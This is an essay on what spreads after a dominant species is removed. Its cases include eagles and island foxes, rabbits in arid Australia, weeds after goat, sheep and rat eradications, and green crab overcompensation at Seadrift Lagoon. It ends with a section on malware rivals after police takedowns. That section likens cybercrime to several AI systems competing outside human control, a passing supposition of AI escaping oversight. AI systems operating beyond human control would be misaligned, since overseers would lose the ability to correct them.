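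On Santa Rosa, by comparison, golden eagles had fed on the fawns of introduced deer, but managers began removing the deer and elk only in 2011, five years after the last eagles had gone. By then, the estimated risk that the island's foxes would fall to 30 or fewer within 50 years was below 5%. So foxes could recover while the eagles' other food remained, as long as the eagles were gone. Managers removed that food to make it less likely that new eagles would settle.

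The bald eagles may have killed some foxes. Collins and colleagues report bald eagle feathers at fox carcasses on Santa Rosa, and in 2010 people watching a webcam saw a bald eagle bring a dead fox to its nest on Santa Cruz. According to the National Park Service's *Endangered Island Fox*, it is not known whether the bird killed the fox or found it dead. The fox populations still kept growing.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service took the three northern subspecies off the endangered list in 2016. Santa Cruz now has about 3,000 foxes, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Path of the Island Fox* (2026). Santa Rosa had about 2,800 before a recent fire, which has probably reduced the number. San Miguel has a little over 300, down from more than 700 in 2015. Its foxes were already struggling with drought, crowding and an intestinal parasite in 2014, when 15 collared foxes died there, none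 of them killed by eagles.

### Removing rabbits in arid Australia

Australia has a similar problem, but on too large a scale to remove the predators first. Rabbits feed introduced cats and red foxes, which also eat small native mammals. *Eradicating abundant invasive prey could cause unexpected and varied biodiversity outcomes* (Lurgi, Ritchie and Fordham, 2018) uses a computer model with three predators (cats, foxes and dingoes) and three kinds of prey (rabbits, kangaroos and bilbies). The bilby, a burrowing marsupial, represents all small native mammals.

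They let the simulated populations settle for 150 years, removed a fixed share of the rabbits every three months for 50 years, then stopped and watched for another 50. They tried nine levels of removal, from 10% to 90%, each with the same 5,000 sets of starting numbers.

While control lasted, small mammals did best when managers removed 30% to 40% of the rabbits at each step. When managers removed more than 70%, small mammals were scarcer than under lighter control, for two reasons. With fewer rabbits, kangaroos increased and ate more of the plants that small mammals need (a competitor release). Each cat also killed more small mammals. Lurgi and colleagues describe both cats and foxes as turning to native prey, but in their results the foxes' predation on small mammals did not change.

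Cats and foxes declined at every level of rabbit removal, partly because there were more kangaroos to feed dingoes, which kill cats and foxes. This eventually helped the small mammals. When rabbit control stopped, small mammal numbers dipped and then rose steeply, most of all where removal had been heaviest. They fell again as the rabbits returned.

The team calls the harm from heavy removal short-term, but it measured that harm in the last ten of the 50 years of control, so in this model the harm can last for decades. A widespread species might survive that long at reduced numbers, but the Santa Cruz foxes in 2000 probably could not have.

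The model may exaggerate the switch to native mammals, because its cats and foxes can eat only those when rabbits are scarce, while real ones can also eat reptiles and insects. The team had no separate data on how cat populations grow and shrink, so it assumed they behave like fox populations. It did not simulate complete eradication, which it considered very unlikely in arid Australia.

Field evidence is more encouraging than the model's results for heavy removal. Researchers found that small native mammals recovered after a newly released rabbit virus severely reduced rabbit numbers. But earlier studies of rabbit control recorded cats eating more of other prey.

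## Weeds after the removal of goats, sheep and rats

Managers on Santa Cruz Island shot tens of thousands of sheep before they began catching eagles, and some introduced plants spread after the shooting. Invasive plants have also spread on tropical islands after goat eradications and, less certainly, after one rat eradication. Native plants recovered at most of these places, sometimes competing directly with the invasive plants.

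### How animals hold weeds down

Goats and sheep can suppress introduced weeds because they eat many kinds of plant. *Feral Goats on Raoul Island. II. Diet and Notes on the Flora* describes the stomach contents of 103 goats that hunters shot on a New Zealand island in 1982 and 1983. The goats had eaten at least 48 plant species, most of them native.

Whether a particular weed gains when the animals go depends partly on how its neighbours respond. Suppose that grazing lowers the weed's yearly growth rate by g, and that each extra unit of native vegetation lowers it by c. After the animals have gone, the growth rate changes by about

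g − c × (N₁ − N₀)

where N₀ is the amount of native vegetation before the removal and N₁ the amount afterwards. In the first years N₁ is hardly larger than N₀, because shrubs and trees grow slowly, so almost any weed that the animals used to eat will do better. Once the shrubs have grown, the second term may exceed the first, and the weed declines. For a weed that the animals never ate, g is zero. If it depended on bare, trampled soil, it may start to lose ground immediately.

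Rats eat flowers, seeds and seedlings. This limits a plant only if it produces few seeds relative to the number of places where they could grow. If a vine drops 1,000 seeds around a gap with room for one new vine, rats that eat 900 of them make almost no difference, but a vine that drops only ten may leave no offspring. *Costs and benefits for biodiversity following rat and cat eradication* reports that 15 of the 34 plant species that botanists monitored on Little Barrier Island gained seedlings after the rat eradication. Rats apparently limited some plants much more than others.

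### Why the plants are harder to remove

Weed seeds may survive in the soil for years after a team pulls up the last plant, whereas a goat eradication is complete once the last goat on the island is shot. *Turning the tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002), a conference volume on eradication, explains that eradicating plants typically takes a long campaign of repeatedly removing them before they set seed.

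Weeders therefore have to search each area again before new plants can fruit, and keep searching for longer than the seeds survive. On Raoul Island, black passionfruit can fruit at nine months old, and castor oil plant seeds last more than 19 years. If weeders miss one castor oil plant and it fruits, they have to watch that spot for another two decades.

Suppose there are 1,000 plants and each search finds and removes nine in ten. Without new growth, three searches would leave one plant. But if buried seeds produce 50 new plants between searches, the number left after each search settles at about six, and any that fruit will add more seeds to the soil.

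Searchers may find fewer than nine plants in ten. Purple guava seedlings on Raoul look very similar to two plants that grow nowhere else, and Mysore thorn, a vine, is hard to see among tall ferns. Birds also carry some seeds beyond the search area. Veitch and Clout note that plants spread by birds or wind are more likely to return to a cleared island than those spread by gravity or browsing mammals.

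These difficulties grow with the area the weed covers. According to a count published in 2012, the only successful eradications of wild-growing weeds in New Zealand began when the plant covered less than one hectare.

### A vine on Sarigan

Sarigan is an uninhabited volcanic island of about 500 hectares in the Northern Mariana Islands, in the western Pacific. Feral goats and pigs had lived there for at least fifty years, and the forest was giving way to grassland. In early 1998 a team removed 904 goats and 68 pigs, mainly to restore habitat for an endangered bird, the Micronesian megapode. Six more goats were removed on later trips.

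Kessler, who took part, reports the results in the same conference volume. Botanists marked out 13 permanent plots a year before the eradication and surveyed them again every year from 1998 to 2000.

| Number of species in the plots | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| All plants | 7 | 25 |
| Trees | 4 | 9 |
| Herbs and weeds | 1 | 11 |
| Grasses and sedges | 1 | 4 |

All the tree species except papaya were native, and the number of tree seedlings rose steadily. Plots in the grassland went from almost bare soil to complete plant cover.

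The vine *Operculina ventricosa* appeared in the plots only after the eradication. Kessler had never seen it on Sarigan before, but it soon covered most of the native forest in the central valley and the surrounding grassland. Botanists had recorded it on the island in 1979, and goats, which readily eat it, had probably kept it scarce.

The evidence for a release is fairly good, even though no comparison island kept its goats. The vine had been on Sarigan for at least about two decades without becoming conspicuous, then spread within three years of the removal. A run of good weather could perhaps have helped, but it would have had to begin at just the right time. The size of the increase is less certain, because Kessler describes the vine's spread without measuring it. The species counts also come from a tiny sample, since the plots covered two square metres each and 26 square metres in total.

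It is also unclear how much harm the vine did. Young trees were still growing up through it in 2000. Megapodes foraged in the vine, which also shaded damaged ground and kept it moist. Kessler considered most of the changes on Sarigan positive but thought that only further monitoring would show the vine's effect on the forest.

### Grasses and fennel on Santa Cruz Island, California

About 20,000 feral sheep lived on Santa Cruz by the 1980s, more than twice as many per acre as mainland ranches would keep. The Nature Conservancy began eradicating them from the western 90% of the island in late 1981 and finished in 1988, after shooting about 36,000. It also removed nearly all the cattle that year.

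In another paper in the 2002 volume, Klinger, Schuyler and Sterner followed the grasslands from 1984, when sheep still occupied most of the areas they sampled, to 1993. They surveyed up to 21 plots in seven springs. Introduced plants made up less than a third of the species they found but more than two-thirds of all the records. Plant cover was 37% greater in 1991–1993 than in 1984–1989, but the number of native species did not rise. Native plants were less frequent where introduced ones were common.

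A drought makes these changes hard to interpret. Every year from 1984 to 1991 except 1986 was dry, and heavy rain returned in 1992 and 1993. Plant cover rose and fell with rainfall, so some of the increase would probably have happened even if the sheep had stayed.

Comparing areas within the island is more informative, because the drought affected all of it. Up to 1989, introduced grasses were less frequent in the areas sheep had grazed most heavily than in other areas, but from 1991 they were more frequent there. Native grasses showed the same reversal, which suggests that the sheep had been suppressing both. Introduced grasses were far more common to begin with, however, and took most of the space. Klinger and colleagues conclude that the plants displacing native species were already growing in those places and had not newly invaded.

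Most of the island's rarer plants seemed to do well. Of 43 species or subspecies found only on California's islands, 33 turned up in more one-kilometre squares in 1995–96 than in 1991–92. But the surveys began three years after the eradication ended, so they show an increase during the recovery but include no measurement from before it. The end of the drought may have helped here too.

Two of the five rarest plants declined sharply. *Dudleya nesiotica*, a succulent that grows on about 100 hectares at the island's western tip, fell from 30.6 stems per square metre in 1993 to 3.6 in 1998 as introduced plants and their dead stems built up around it. The small herb *Thysanocarpus conchuliferus* grew at 11 known sites in 1991 but at only one of them in 1998. Introduced grass had spread at all 11 sites, although feral pigs had also dug up five of them.

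Twelve years after sheep were removed from one area of the grassland, native grasses had increased greatly there, and every introduced grass except wild oats had declined. Almost all the other introduced herbs had also declined, perhaps because they had benefited from the disturbance caused by sheep. Many native herbs had become scarcer too. This was a single grassland, but the result fits the idea that weeds gain most in the first years after removal, before slower-growing competitors recover.

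Shrubs took longer still to recover. Beltran, Kreidler and colleagues repeated a 1980 survey 28 years after the sheep eradication (*Passive Recovery of Vegetation after Herbivore Eradication on Santa Cruz Island, California*). Native shrubs such as coyote brush and California sage were replacing grassland without being planted, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Undergraduates research and publish study on plant recovery*.

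Fennel, a tall Mediterranean herb, is the island's best-known weed to spread after the grazers had gone, but the evidence for what caused its spread is weaker than for the grasses. Klinger and colleagues give no measurements of fennel and call the removal of cattle and sheep "a likely trigger". Power, Stanley and colleagues (2014), in *Native Plant Recovery in Study Plots After Fennel (Foeniculum vulgare) Control*, state more firmly that removing the herbivores allowed it to spread. The cattle left in the same year as the last sheep, and the drought ended soon afterwards, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

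The fennel also complicated the next eradication, that of feral pigs. By 1999 it formed dense groves about 2.4 metres tall that sheltered the pigs (Los Angeles Times, 1999). As part of their campaign against the pigs, managers were considering clearing the fennel with fire and aerial herbicide.

### Blackberry on Santiago

The weed on Santiago, in Ecuador's Galápagos Islands, was a newer arrival. It was *Rubus niveus*, an Asian blackberry also called hill raspberry, which grows into spiny thickets up to four metres high. Farmers had brought it to two other Galápagos islands by the early 1970s, but it was not discovered on Santiago until 2001.

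Renteria, Gardener and colleagues (2012), in *Management of the Invasive Hill Raspberry (Rubus niveus) on Santiago Island, Galapagos*, evaluated the first five years of an attempt to eradicate the plant. The hill raspberry grew in three main infestations, with small patches and scattered plants elsewhere, within an area of about 1,000 hectares. Searchers found new infestations that added about 175 hectares each year. Over five years, that rate would add up to 875 hectares, most of the known total. The yearly figure reflects discovery as well as spread, since some of the plants may have grown unnoticed for years.

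The treatment reduced both the plants and the seeds in the soil where weeders applied it, but they had trouble finding every plant before it fruited. Renteria and colleagues estimate that searchers would need to visit all known and potential sites every four to six months, along closely spaced paths through almost impenetrable thorny forest. The searches would have to continue for four to ten years, until no living seeds remained.

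This would cost about US$10 million over ten years. The yearly cost would be 6.7 times the programme's current spending, which implies that it was spending about US$150,000 a year. By comparison, removing nearly 80,000 goats from all of Santiago had cost US$6.1 million. The herbicide and the new paths would also damage native plants, possibly enough to outweigh the benefit of eradication. Of 30 attempts to eradicate weeds in the Galápagos, only four had succeeded, all against plants with small ranges and short-lived seeds.

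It is unclear how much the goat eradication contributed to the blackberry's spread. Rentería, Gardener and colleagues (2012), in *Possible Impacts of the Invasive Plant Rubus niveus on the Native Vegetation*, write that the plant is spreading rapidly on the islands it reached most recently, "especially following the eradication of introduced herbivores". But they mention this only as background, and their own measurements come from a different island. The explanation is plausible, because nearly 80,000 goats would have eaten a great many young blackberry plants.

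The timing makes it difficult to test whether removing the goats released the blackberry. Hunters removed the goats between 2001 and 2006, and searchers first found the blackberry just as that work was starting. The blackberry therefore never lived for long alongside a full population of goats, as the vine on Sarigan had. A vigorous plant that has just reached a suitable island can spread quickly without any release. Managers had also eradicated Santiago's feral pigs (Cruz, Donlan and colleagues, 2005, *Conservation action in the Galápagos*), and their absence might have mattered too. The goat eradication probably made the blackberry spread faster, but nobody has shown by how much.

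The study from the other island, also called Santa Cruz, gives some idea of what the blackberry could do to Santiago's forests. Rentería and colleagues compared 124 small plots in one of the last remnants of a forest dominated by *Scalesia*, a tree found only in the Galápagos. Plots with more than 60% blackberry cover had an average of 56% fewer plant species than plots with less. They suggest keeping blackberry cover below 40%. They acknowledge that a single survey can't prove the blackberry caused the difference. The blackberry might, for instance, grow best where the trees had already thinned.

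Galápagos Conservancy's *Developing a Biocontrol Agent to Eradicate the Invasive Asian Blackberry* reports that the blackberry covers 30,000 hectares across five Galápagos islands. Since 2016, researchers have been looking for a natural enemy from Asia that would attack it. The islands have no native plants of the same genus, which reduces the risk to other species. The rust fungi tested so far have not been effective against the Galápagos form of the plant. Researchers have therefore sown its seeds near the border between China and Myanmar, hoping that a more suitable rust will infect the seedlings. Any promising strain would still have to pass tests for harm to other species.

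If a rust works, it may suppress the blackberry roughly as the goats did, but without harming the native plants. Because the fungus depends on living blackberry leaves, it is more likely to keep the plant scarce than to eradicate it, which is the charity's stated aim.

### Raoul Island after the rats

Raoul, at about 2,950 hectares, is the largest of New Zealand's Kermadec Islands. Managers eradicated its goats in 1984, which saved several native plants from near-extinction. They eradicated its two rat species in 2002, and the last cats had gone by 2004. A weeding programme has run since 1972 and has eradicated eleven plant species. It now concentrates on nine that can transform the forest.

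The people who run the programme say weeding became harder once rats were no longer eating flowers, seeds and seedlings. They name Mysore thorn, black passionfruit and yellow guava as examples. Weeders have recorded every plant they remove since late 1997, so several years of figures predate the rat eradication.

| Weed | Plants found after the rats had gone | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
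| Black passionfruit | Marked rise from 2004, peak in 2011 | Most of the peak came from one site where eight mature vines had grown |
| Mysore thorn | Fluctuating, peak in 2011 | Many fruiting vines missed until 2010; two cyclones in early 2011 |
| Yellow guava | Small rise from 2011 | Mostly shoots from old roots, not seedlings |
| Purple guava | Rise from 2008, very high in 2016 | Two years without access to the crater after an eruption in 2006 |
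| Grape | Very few, none at new sites after 2012 | Weeders had removed almost all of it before the rat eradication |

Black passionfruit provides the best evidence of a release. It began to increase two years after the rats had gone, and the vine fruits quickly enough to respond in that time. A lack of weeding cannot explain the start of the increase, because teams were still searching the average plot more than once a year until 2011. The evidence for yellow guava is weak because most of the new plants did not grow from seed. The rats' absence may have helped Mysore thorn, but the missed vines and the cyclones could account for much of its 2011 peak.

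Searching for weeds then declined. By 2016 teams covered fewer than a third of the plots, partly because of staff cuts, new safety rules and the work of keeping out new pests. Increases after 2011 are therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing rats. There was also no similar island that still had rats to compare with. Two of the nine weeds, African olive and the castor oil plant, did not increase.

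Botanists set up permanent plots to monitor the rest of the vegetation after the rat eradication. RNZ (2011) reported that damage from Cyclone Bune slowed their 2011 resurvey. The cyclone also complicates comparisons between surveys, because fallen trees let in light that helps many seedlings, both native and introduced.

The weeds may also affect the seabirds that are returning now that the rats and cats have gone. Landing birds can get caught in vines, and thorny vines such as Mysore thorn are the hardest to escape from. The programme's managers estimated that they needed NZ$850,000 a year, instead of NZ$555,000, to search all the plots often enough.

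### Hawaiian forests after the pigs

Rain and storms are less of a problem for a study of feral pigs in Hawaii, because it compared neighbouring pieces of forest. The pigs eat, uproot and trample plants. *Vegetation response to removal of non-native feral pigs* (Cole and Litton, 2013) paired sites inside fences, where managers had removed the pigs between 6.5 and 18.5 years earlier, with sites outside.

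Woody plants rooted in the ground were four times as dense where the pigs had been removed. Native plants had more stems and covered more of the ground, and much less soil was bare. Invasive plants also became more abundant, but this happened at sites where they were established before the removal.

The results did not vary with the time since removal, which suggests that common species recover within 6.5 years. Rare native plants came back only where a few had survived. Cole and Litton compared different places rather than the same place over time, so some differences may be older than the fences, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap across several pairs. They still regard removing the pigs as the most important first step, followed by weeding and by planting the rare species that do not return.

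### What a plant survey before removal can show

Most of the weeds that spread in these cases were already present when the animals were removed. A survey could have identified the vine on Sarigan and the introduced grasses on Santa Cruz as risks, and shown which sites in Hawaii would need weeding. Managers would also need to know whether the animals eat each weed, how long its seeds survive and whether birds carry them. On Sarigan, knowing that the vine was there and that goats ate it would have been enough to justify a warning.

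A survey can also miss a weed if it covers too little ground, as the one on Sarigan missed the vine with 26 square metres of plots. Small plots are good for measuring changes in common plants, but finding scarce ones requires searching large areas. *Diverse native island flora shows rapid initial passive recovery after exotic herbivore removal* (Thomson, McEachern and colleagues, 2022) reports a search of 431 hectares for 68 rare or local native plants on Santa Rosa, the island next to Santa Cruz. Botanists mapped the 39 they found as control of the grazers began, and again about 16 years later, when some 90% of the animals had gone. By then, 36 of the 39 had spread over a larger area. Botanists could map weeds in the same way.

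Even a thorough search can miss plants that animals have eaten down to the ground or that survive only as seeds. Since 1987, botanists on Santa Cruz have found 22 plant species that they had never recorded there or had thought lost. Fourteen of them are introduced, and Klinger and colleagues could not tell whether these had just arrived or had been too scarce to notice.

Managers can look for such hidden plants by fencing off small areas a few years before a removal and seeing what grows. Fenced plots on Macquarie revealed native plants in this way. Managers can also check the stomachs of animals shot early in a campaign to see which weeds they have been eating. Neither method would reveal every risk. For example, a few fenced plots might contain no seeds of the weeds that later spread.

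Klinger and colleagues doubt that managers can predict exactly which species will cause trouble, and advise them to prepare for types of problem instead. Raoul Island is evidence that a specific prediction is sometimes possible. *Assessment of the weed control programme on Raoul Island, Kermadec group* (West 1996) reviewed the island's weeds species by species six years before the rat eradication. Managers also realised that rats were stopping the grapevines from producing fruit. They began eradicating grape in 1998 and had removed almost all of it before they poisoned the rats. Every vine found since has regrown from old roots, and weeders have destroyed the new growth before it could fruit.

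But knowing about a weed in advance did not always prevent it from increasing. Black passionfruit and Mysore thorn had been targets on Raoul for more than twenty years when the rats were eradicated, and both still increased. Grape was easier to deal with because it grew in only about 8% of the search plots, compared with 33% for passionfruit and 18% for Mysore thorn.

If managers had searched Santiago in 2001, they might have found the blackberry while it was still confined to a small area, although its long-lived seeds would have made eradication difficult even then. They could have started weeding during the goat hunt. Postponing the hunt until the blackberry was gone would have left tens of thousands of goats eating the island's native plants for several more years.

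## Seadrift Lagoon: young crabs after the removal of adults

Researchers trying to eradicate European green crabs from Seadrift Lagoon, in central California, trapped them for five years. In the sixth year the lagoon held more crabs than at the start, nearly all of them young. Unlike the weeds that spread after goat eradications, the animals that surged were the same species as those removed. This is the limiting case of release, because the adults had been suppressing their own young, much as rats suppress mice in New Zealand's forests.

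### The trapping and the counts

The green crab had reached the west coast of the United States by 1989. It eats clams, oysters and young native crabs. Seadrift is an artificial seawater pond of about 16 hectares, built in the 1950s for a gated holiday community, according to Washington Sea Grant's *Green Crab Hydra Effect* (2022). A tide gate connects it to the larger Bolinas Lagoon for part of the year. Researchers wanted to learn how much trapping an eradication would take, and they chose Seadrift because it was small and contained.

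At least three times each summer from 2009, Grosholz, Ashton and colleagues set 90 baited traps for four days (*Stage-specific overcompensation, the hydra effect, and the failure to eradicate*, 2021). To estimate the population, they clipped two spines on the shells of several thousand crabs, released them and checked what share of the crabs in later catches had the mark. For example, if a team marks 5,000 crabs and one in 20 caught later has the mark, the lagoon holds about 100,000.

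By these estimates, the lagoon had 125,000 crabs in 2009, fewer than 10,000 in 2013 and about 300,000 in August 2014. More than 97% of the crabs in 2014 were small, according to a project report by Grosholz.

The size of the increase is less certain than it appears from those figures. Washington Sea Grant points out that no population estimate is available for 2013, the low point from which the paper calculates a 30-fold increase. The estimate of the initial population has also changed. It was about 85,000 in a poster from before the outbreak, *Effects of green crab removal in California* (2013).

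The average trap caught slightly fewer crabs in 2014 than in 2009. Grosholz and colleagues attribute this to traps filling up and to juveniles avoiding crowded traps more than adults do. The claim that the population exceeded its original size therefore depends on an estimate based on marked crabs. Full traps distort this estimate less, because they limit the number of crabs caught but not necessarily the share that are marked. The estimate would be too high if marked crabs had learned to avoid traps.

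### How killing adults can produce more young

The traps caught mostly adults, because the smallest crabs could escape through the mesh. Adult green crabs eat small juveniles, and Seadrift has almost no other animals that do. By 2013 few adults were left, but they could still produce a great many larvae, and the tide gate kept most of these in the lagoon. The young crabs of 2014 therefore met few adults and survived in huge numbers. Green crabs grow almost to full size within a year, so by 2015 the survivors were eating the next generation, and the surge ended.

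A mature female can produce up to 185,000 eggs, according to The Revelator, an environmental news site. At that rate, 1,000 females would produce 185 million eggs, and if only about one in 600 survived, the result would be 300,000 crabs.

Overcompensation is "stage-specific" when it raises the numbers of one age class. When the whole population increases, ecologists call it a "hydra effect", after the monster that grew two heads for each one cut off (Sorenson and Cortez, 2020, *How intra-stage and inter-stage competition affect overcompensation in density and hydra effects*). Schroeder (2014) defines the hydra effect more strictly, as a rise in the population's equilibrium or its average over time. The outbreak at Seadrift lasted one year, and the population then settled well below its 2009 level, so it is a good example of overcompensation but not of a hydra effect in the strict sense.

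Grosholz and colleagues fitted a curve to the relationship between adults in one year and juveniles in the next:

y = exp(−0.00015145x + 6.52)

Here x is the number of adults caught per 720 trap-days, and y is the number of juveniles caught per 720 trap-days a year later. The curve predicts a catch of about 149 juveniles the year after a catch of 10,000 adults, and about 583, nearly four times as many, after a catch of 1,000 adults.

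The curve shows the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size. Its maximum is 679 juveniles, or fewer than one per trap per day, which is too few for a summer when crabs filled the traps. It also reaches that maximum when there are no adults, although a closed population without adults has no young.

A more realistic formula multiplies the number of young produced by the share that the adults leave alive. Suppose each adult adds 100 young to a lagoon, and a share exp(−A/2,000) of the young survives when A adults are present.

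| Adults | Young produced | Share surviving | Surviving young |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.7% | 6,700 |
| 2,000 | 200,000 | 37% | 74,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 90% | 18,000 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Killing 80% of the adults in this example increases the number of surviving young elevenfold. Even killing 98% leaves almost three times as many young as before. The number of young falls below its starting level only when fewer than about 70 adults remain, a cut of more than 99%. An eradication attempt that falls just short can therefore be worse than doing nothing, at least for a year.

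Models had predicted this kind of result well before the outbreak. Zipkin, Kraft and colleagues (2009), in *When can efforts to control nuisance and invasive species backfire*, found significant potential for overcompensation in species that produce many young, even if fairly few of them survive each year. In the field, smallmouth bass in a lake in upstate New York became more abundant after seven years of removal, and most of the additional fish were juveniles. But Grosholz and colleagues found no earlier single-species field study that compared a harvested population with similar unharvested ones.

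### The evidence that trapping caused the outbreak

A warm year or a favourable current could also have produced many young crabs, so the team checked surveys of four other bays, made in most years from 2009 to 2016. None of the bays, including Bolinas Lagoon right next to Seadrift, had a similar increase in 2014.

One of the four bays, Bodega Harbor, may not have been a proper comparison. Grosholz and colleagues describe all four as unharvested, but Turner, de Rivera and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Population Increase as a Possible Outcome to Management of Invasive Species*, studied a removal of green crabs there. Leaving it out would not change the result, since the other three bays had no surge either.

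The bigger difficulty is that all four comparison sites are open to the sea. They make a regional cause unlikely, but they cannot show what would have happened without trapping in an enclosed pond full of green crabs. This experiment also had only one treated lagoon, whereas the replicated experiment in New Zealand's forests had several treated sites.

The team tested cannibalism in 81 tank trials. For 48 hours, each tank held one larger crab, five juveniles and five small clams as alternative food. The larger the crab was relative to the juveniles, the more of them it ate. Grosholz and colleagues estimate that a crab 4.75 times as wide as a juvenile has a 50% chance of eating it. An adult 60 millimetres across would have that chance of eating a juvenile of about 13 millimetres. Crabs of similar size rarely ate one another, which helps explain why cannibalism among the young crabs of 2014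 did not quickly bring their numbers back down.

The estimated chance rises to 90% when the adult is 8.25 times as wide. That ratio is just beyond anything the team tested, because the largest crab measured 82 millimetres and the smallest juveniles 10. Relative size explained only about 16% of the variation between trials. The trials show that adults can eat many juveniles, but a juvenile has fewer places to escape to in a small tank than in a lagoon.

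The researchers tethered juvenile crabs at the trapping sites and recorded how many were eaten. Losses were much higher at Seadrift in 2009 and 2014 than at Bolinas, which had few adults. Adult green crabs were probably responsible, since Seadrift has few other predators.

The 2014 result doesn't quite fit the theory, however. If more than 97% of the 300,000 crabs were small, there were fewer than 9,000 large ones, which is close to the total for 2013. It isn't obvious why so few adults would eat many juveniles in 2014 but not the year before. Perhaps the fastest-growing new crabs had already begun to eat the smaller ones. Tethering juveniles at Seadrift when adults were scarcest would have tested the theory more directly.

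Genetic data make it unlikely that the young crabs came from elsewhere. The team compared crabs from six sites between British Columbia and central California. Those from Seadrift differed slightly but consistently from all the others, which did not differ significantly from one another. The Seadrift crabs were already distinct in 2011. Bolinas Lagoon, the nearest possible source, was not among the six sites, but it had few crabs and no surge of its own, so it probably did not supply hundreds of thousands of young.

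More breeding may have contributed to the outbreak. An unusually high share of females carried eggs in 2013, possibly because the surviving adults had more to eat. The share was nearly as high in 2011, though, and no outbreak followed in 2012. Grosholz and colleagues conclude that the scarcity of adults was the necessary condition.

That is the best explanation available, but it rests on one outbreak. Nobody has reduced the lagoon's crabs to the same level again to see whether the young surge a second time, and nobody knows how many adults would have prevented the outbreak. There is strong evidence that trapping contributed, but only weak evidence for a particular danger level, such as 10,000 crabs.

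### From eradication to functional eradication

After the outbreak, the team stopped trying to eradicate the crabs and tried to keep their numbers low. Continued trapping held the population at 30,000 to 50,000 between 2015 and 2018, with no second outbreak. The paper describes this as about 30% of the maximum, but it is only 10% to 17% of the maximum of 300,000, and closer to 30% of the 2009 population.

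Green and Grosholz (2021) developed the new aim into a general approach in *Functional eradication as a framework for invasive species control*. In functional eradication, managers keep an invader's population below the level at which it does serious harm.

Setting the target requires knowing how harm changes with the invader's numbers, and the two often don't change in proportion. Removing half of the invaders may bring back few native animals if the remaining half can still eat most of the natives' young, while removing slightly more may allow a recovery. Red lionfish eat native reef fish in the western Atlantic. Green and Grosholz calculate that keeping lionfish below 25 per hectare could prevent this predation from reducing native fish populations.

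Few managers have such a number. Green and Grosholz surveyed more than 200 people who manage aquatic invaders in the United States and Canada and found that 98% lacked targets for suppression or ecological recovery, although most had data they could use to set one (Grosholz, Chang and colleagues, 2022, *Eradication failure and the use functional eradication for managing aquatic invasive species*).

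The target population for green crabs may need a lower limit as well as an upper one. Grosholz told The Revelator that managers should reduce such species enough to limit the harm, but not so far that they can rebound. At Seadrift, a population of 30,000 to 50,000 crabs seems large enough to prevent a rebound, since no outbreak followed in those four years.

It is less clear whether it meets the first. According to the 2013 poster, native shore crabs became larger and more numerous soon after trapping began, but green crab numbers were then falling towards their lowest level. NOAA, the US agency that manages the surrounding marine sanctuary, says in *Green Crab Removal Project* that the lagoon's biodiversity has rebounded, but gives no figures.

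Like other forms of control, the trapping has no end date. NOAA describes four removals every summer, each lasting a week, with 90 traps a day. Volunteers do much of the work, and local farms use the crabs as fertiliser.

### Why the study is not a case against trapping

Grosholz advised people trying to eradicate this type of species to "stop, back away". He meant that they should give up on complete eradication, and his own team kept trapping. But headlines about the study alarmed people in Washington State, where green crabs were spreading.

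Washington Sea Grant, a university programme that monitors green crabs in Washington State, calls Seadrift an edge case. Natural bays have predatory fish and larger native crabs that eat young green crabs even when adult green crabs are scarce. Tides also carry many larvae out to sea, so not all the young settle where the adults were trapped. After several years of trapping at places such as Dungeness Spit and Drayton Harbor, the programme had seen no sign of overcompensation.

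Evidence from Bodega Harbor supports this view. Turner and colleagues, including Grosholz, measured how often adults there ate juveniles, with and without other prey, and how well tethered juveniles survived among different numbers of adults. They found very little cannibalism and predicted that removing adults would not cause a surge. Surveys before and after the removal showed no significant rise in the number of juveniles compared with nearby populations. Other managers could run the same tests before trapping.

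In open bays, local trapping stops affecting the number of crabs if enough larvae drift in from elsewhere, according to *The transition from resistance to acceptance*, a modelling study. Seadrift's isolation prevents this but makes overcompensation more likely. It also means eradication there might last, if someone found a way to catch the juveniles along with the adults.

Trapping can change a population without causing an outbreak. *An integrated integral projection model (IPM2)* (Keller, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) used four years of catches from Drayton Harbor to predict the long-term effects of different amounts of trapping. In its predictions, extremely heavy trapping reduced the total number of crabs but increased the number of small ones. The benefit to native species would depend on how much of the damage comes from large crabs.

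Trapping has had mixed results elsewhere. Green crab numbers have fallen significantly in parts of North Puget Sound under sustained heavy trapping, according to the Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Long-term management plan published for controlling invasive European green crabs* (2024). *Trapping Callinectes sapidus (Atlantic Blue Crab) in the Mediterranean*, a review of trapping programmes, finds that lasting success is rare and rebounds are common. One of its few examples of temporary success is the Lummi Sea Pond in Washington, which Washington Sea Grant had singled out as closely resembling Seadrift.

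A record catch can have causes other than overcompensation. OPB's *2 million invasive green crabs captured along Washington shorelines* (2026) reports that trappers in Washington caught more than 2 million green crabs between July 2025 and June 2026, more than in all previous years combined. About 1.9 million came from Willapa Bay, where the water had been unusually warm the previous winter. Warmer winter water helps juveniles survive. Nobody knows how many green crabs live in the state, and a catch can rise because there are more crabs or because people set more traps. To find out whether trapping had added to the increase, researchers would need to compare Willapa Bay with similar bays where nobody was trapping, which is the kind of comparison the Seadrift team tried to make.

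## Malware: what grew after police takedowns

When police shut down one online criminal service, its rivals usually keep running, so cybercrime is a good place to look for release. Among systems that have been measured, it is probably also the closest to several AI systems competing outside human control. Rivals gained most clearly where they had been competing for infected machines, and the results were more mixed where they competed for customers or skilled criminals.

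### What the rivals compete for

Malware is software that damages a computer or lets someone else control it. A botnet is a large group of infected machines, often home routers and security cameras with outdated software, that one operator controls remotely. Botnets can carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks to the public, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment.

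Botnets need vulnerable machines, and booters need paying customers. Ransomware developers need skilled criminals, called affiliates, to break into victims' networks. *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes how developers lease their ransomware to affiliates for a share of the profits.

Malware can compete for machines directly by deleting other malware. The RondoDox botnet removes competing malware from the routers and video recorders it infects and then keeps other malware out, according to Trend Micro's *The Industrialization of Botnets*. If police shut down a botnet but its machines stay online and vulnerable, a rival botnet can infect them. That would be competitor release, like the increase in mice after rats were removed from New Zealand's forests.

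Unlike rats, criminals can come back under another name. This is displacement, but in a list of active groups it can look just like release, in which a group grows because a competitor has disappeared. Criminologists also call it displacement when customers move to a different service, but for the service that gains them, this is release.

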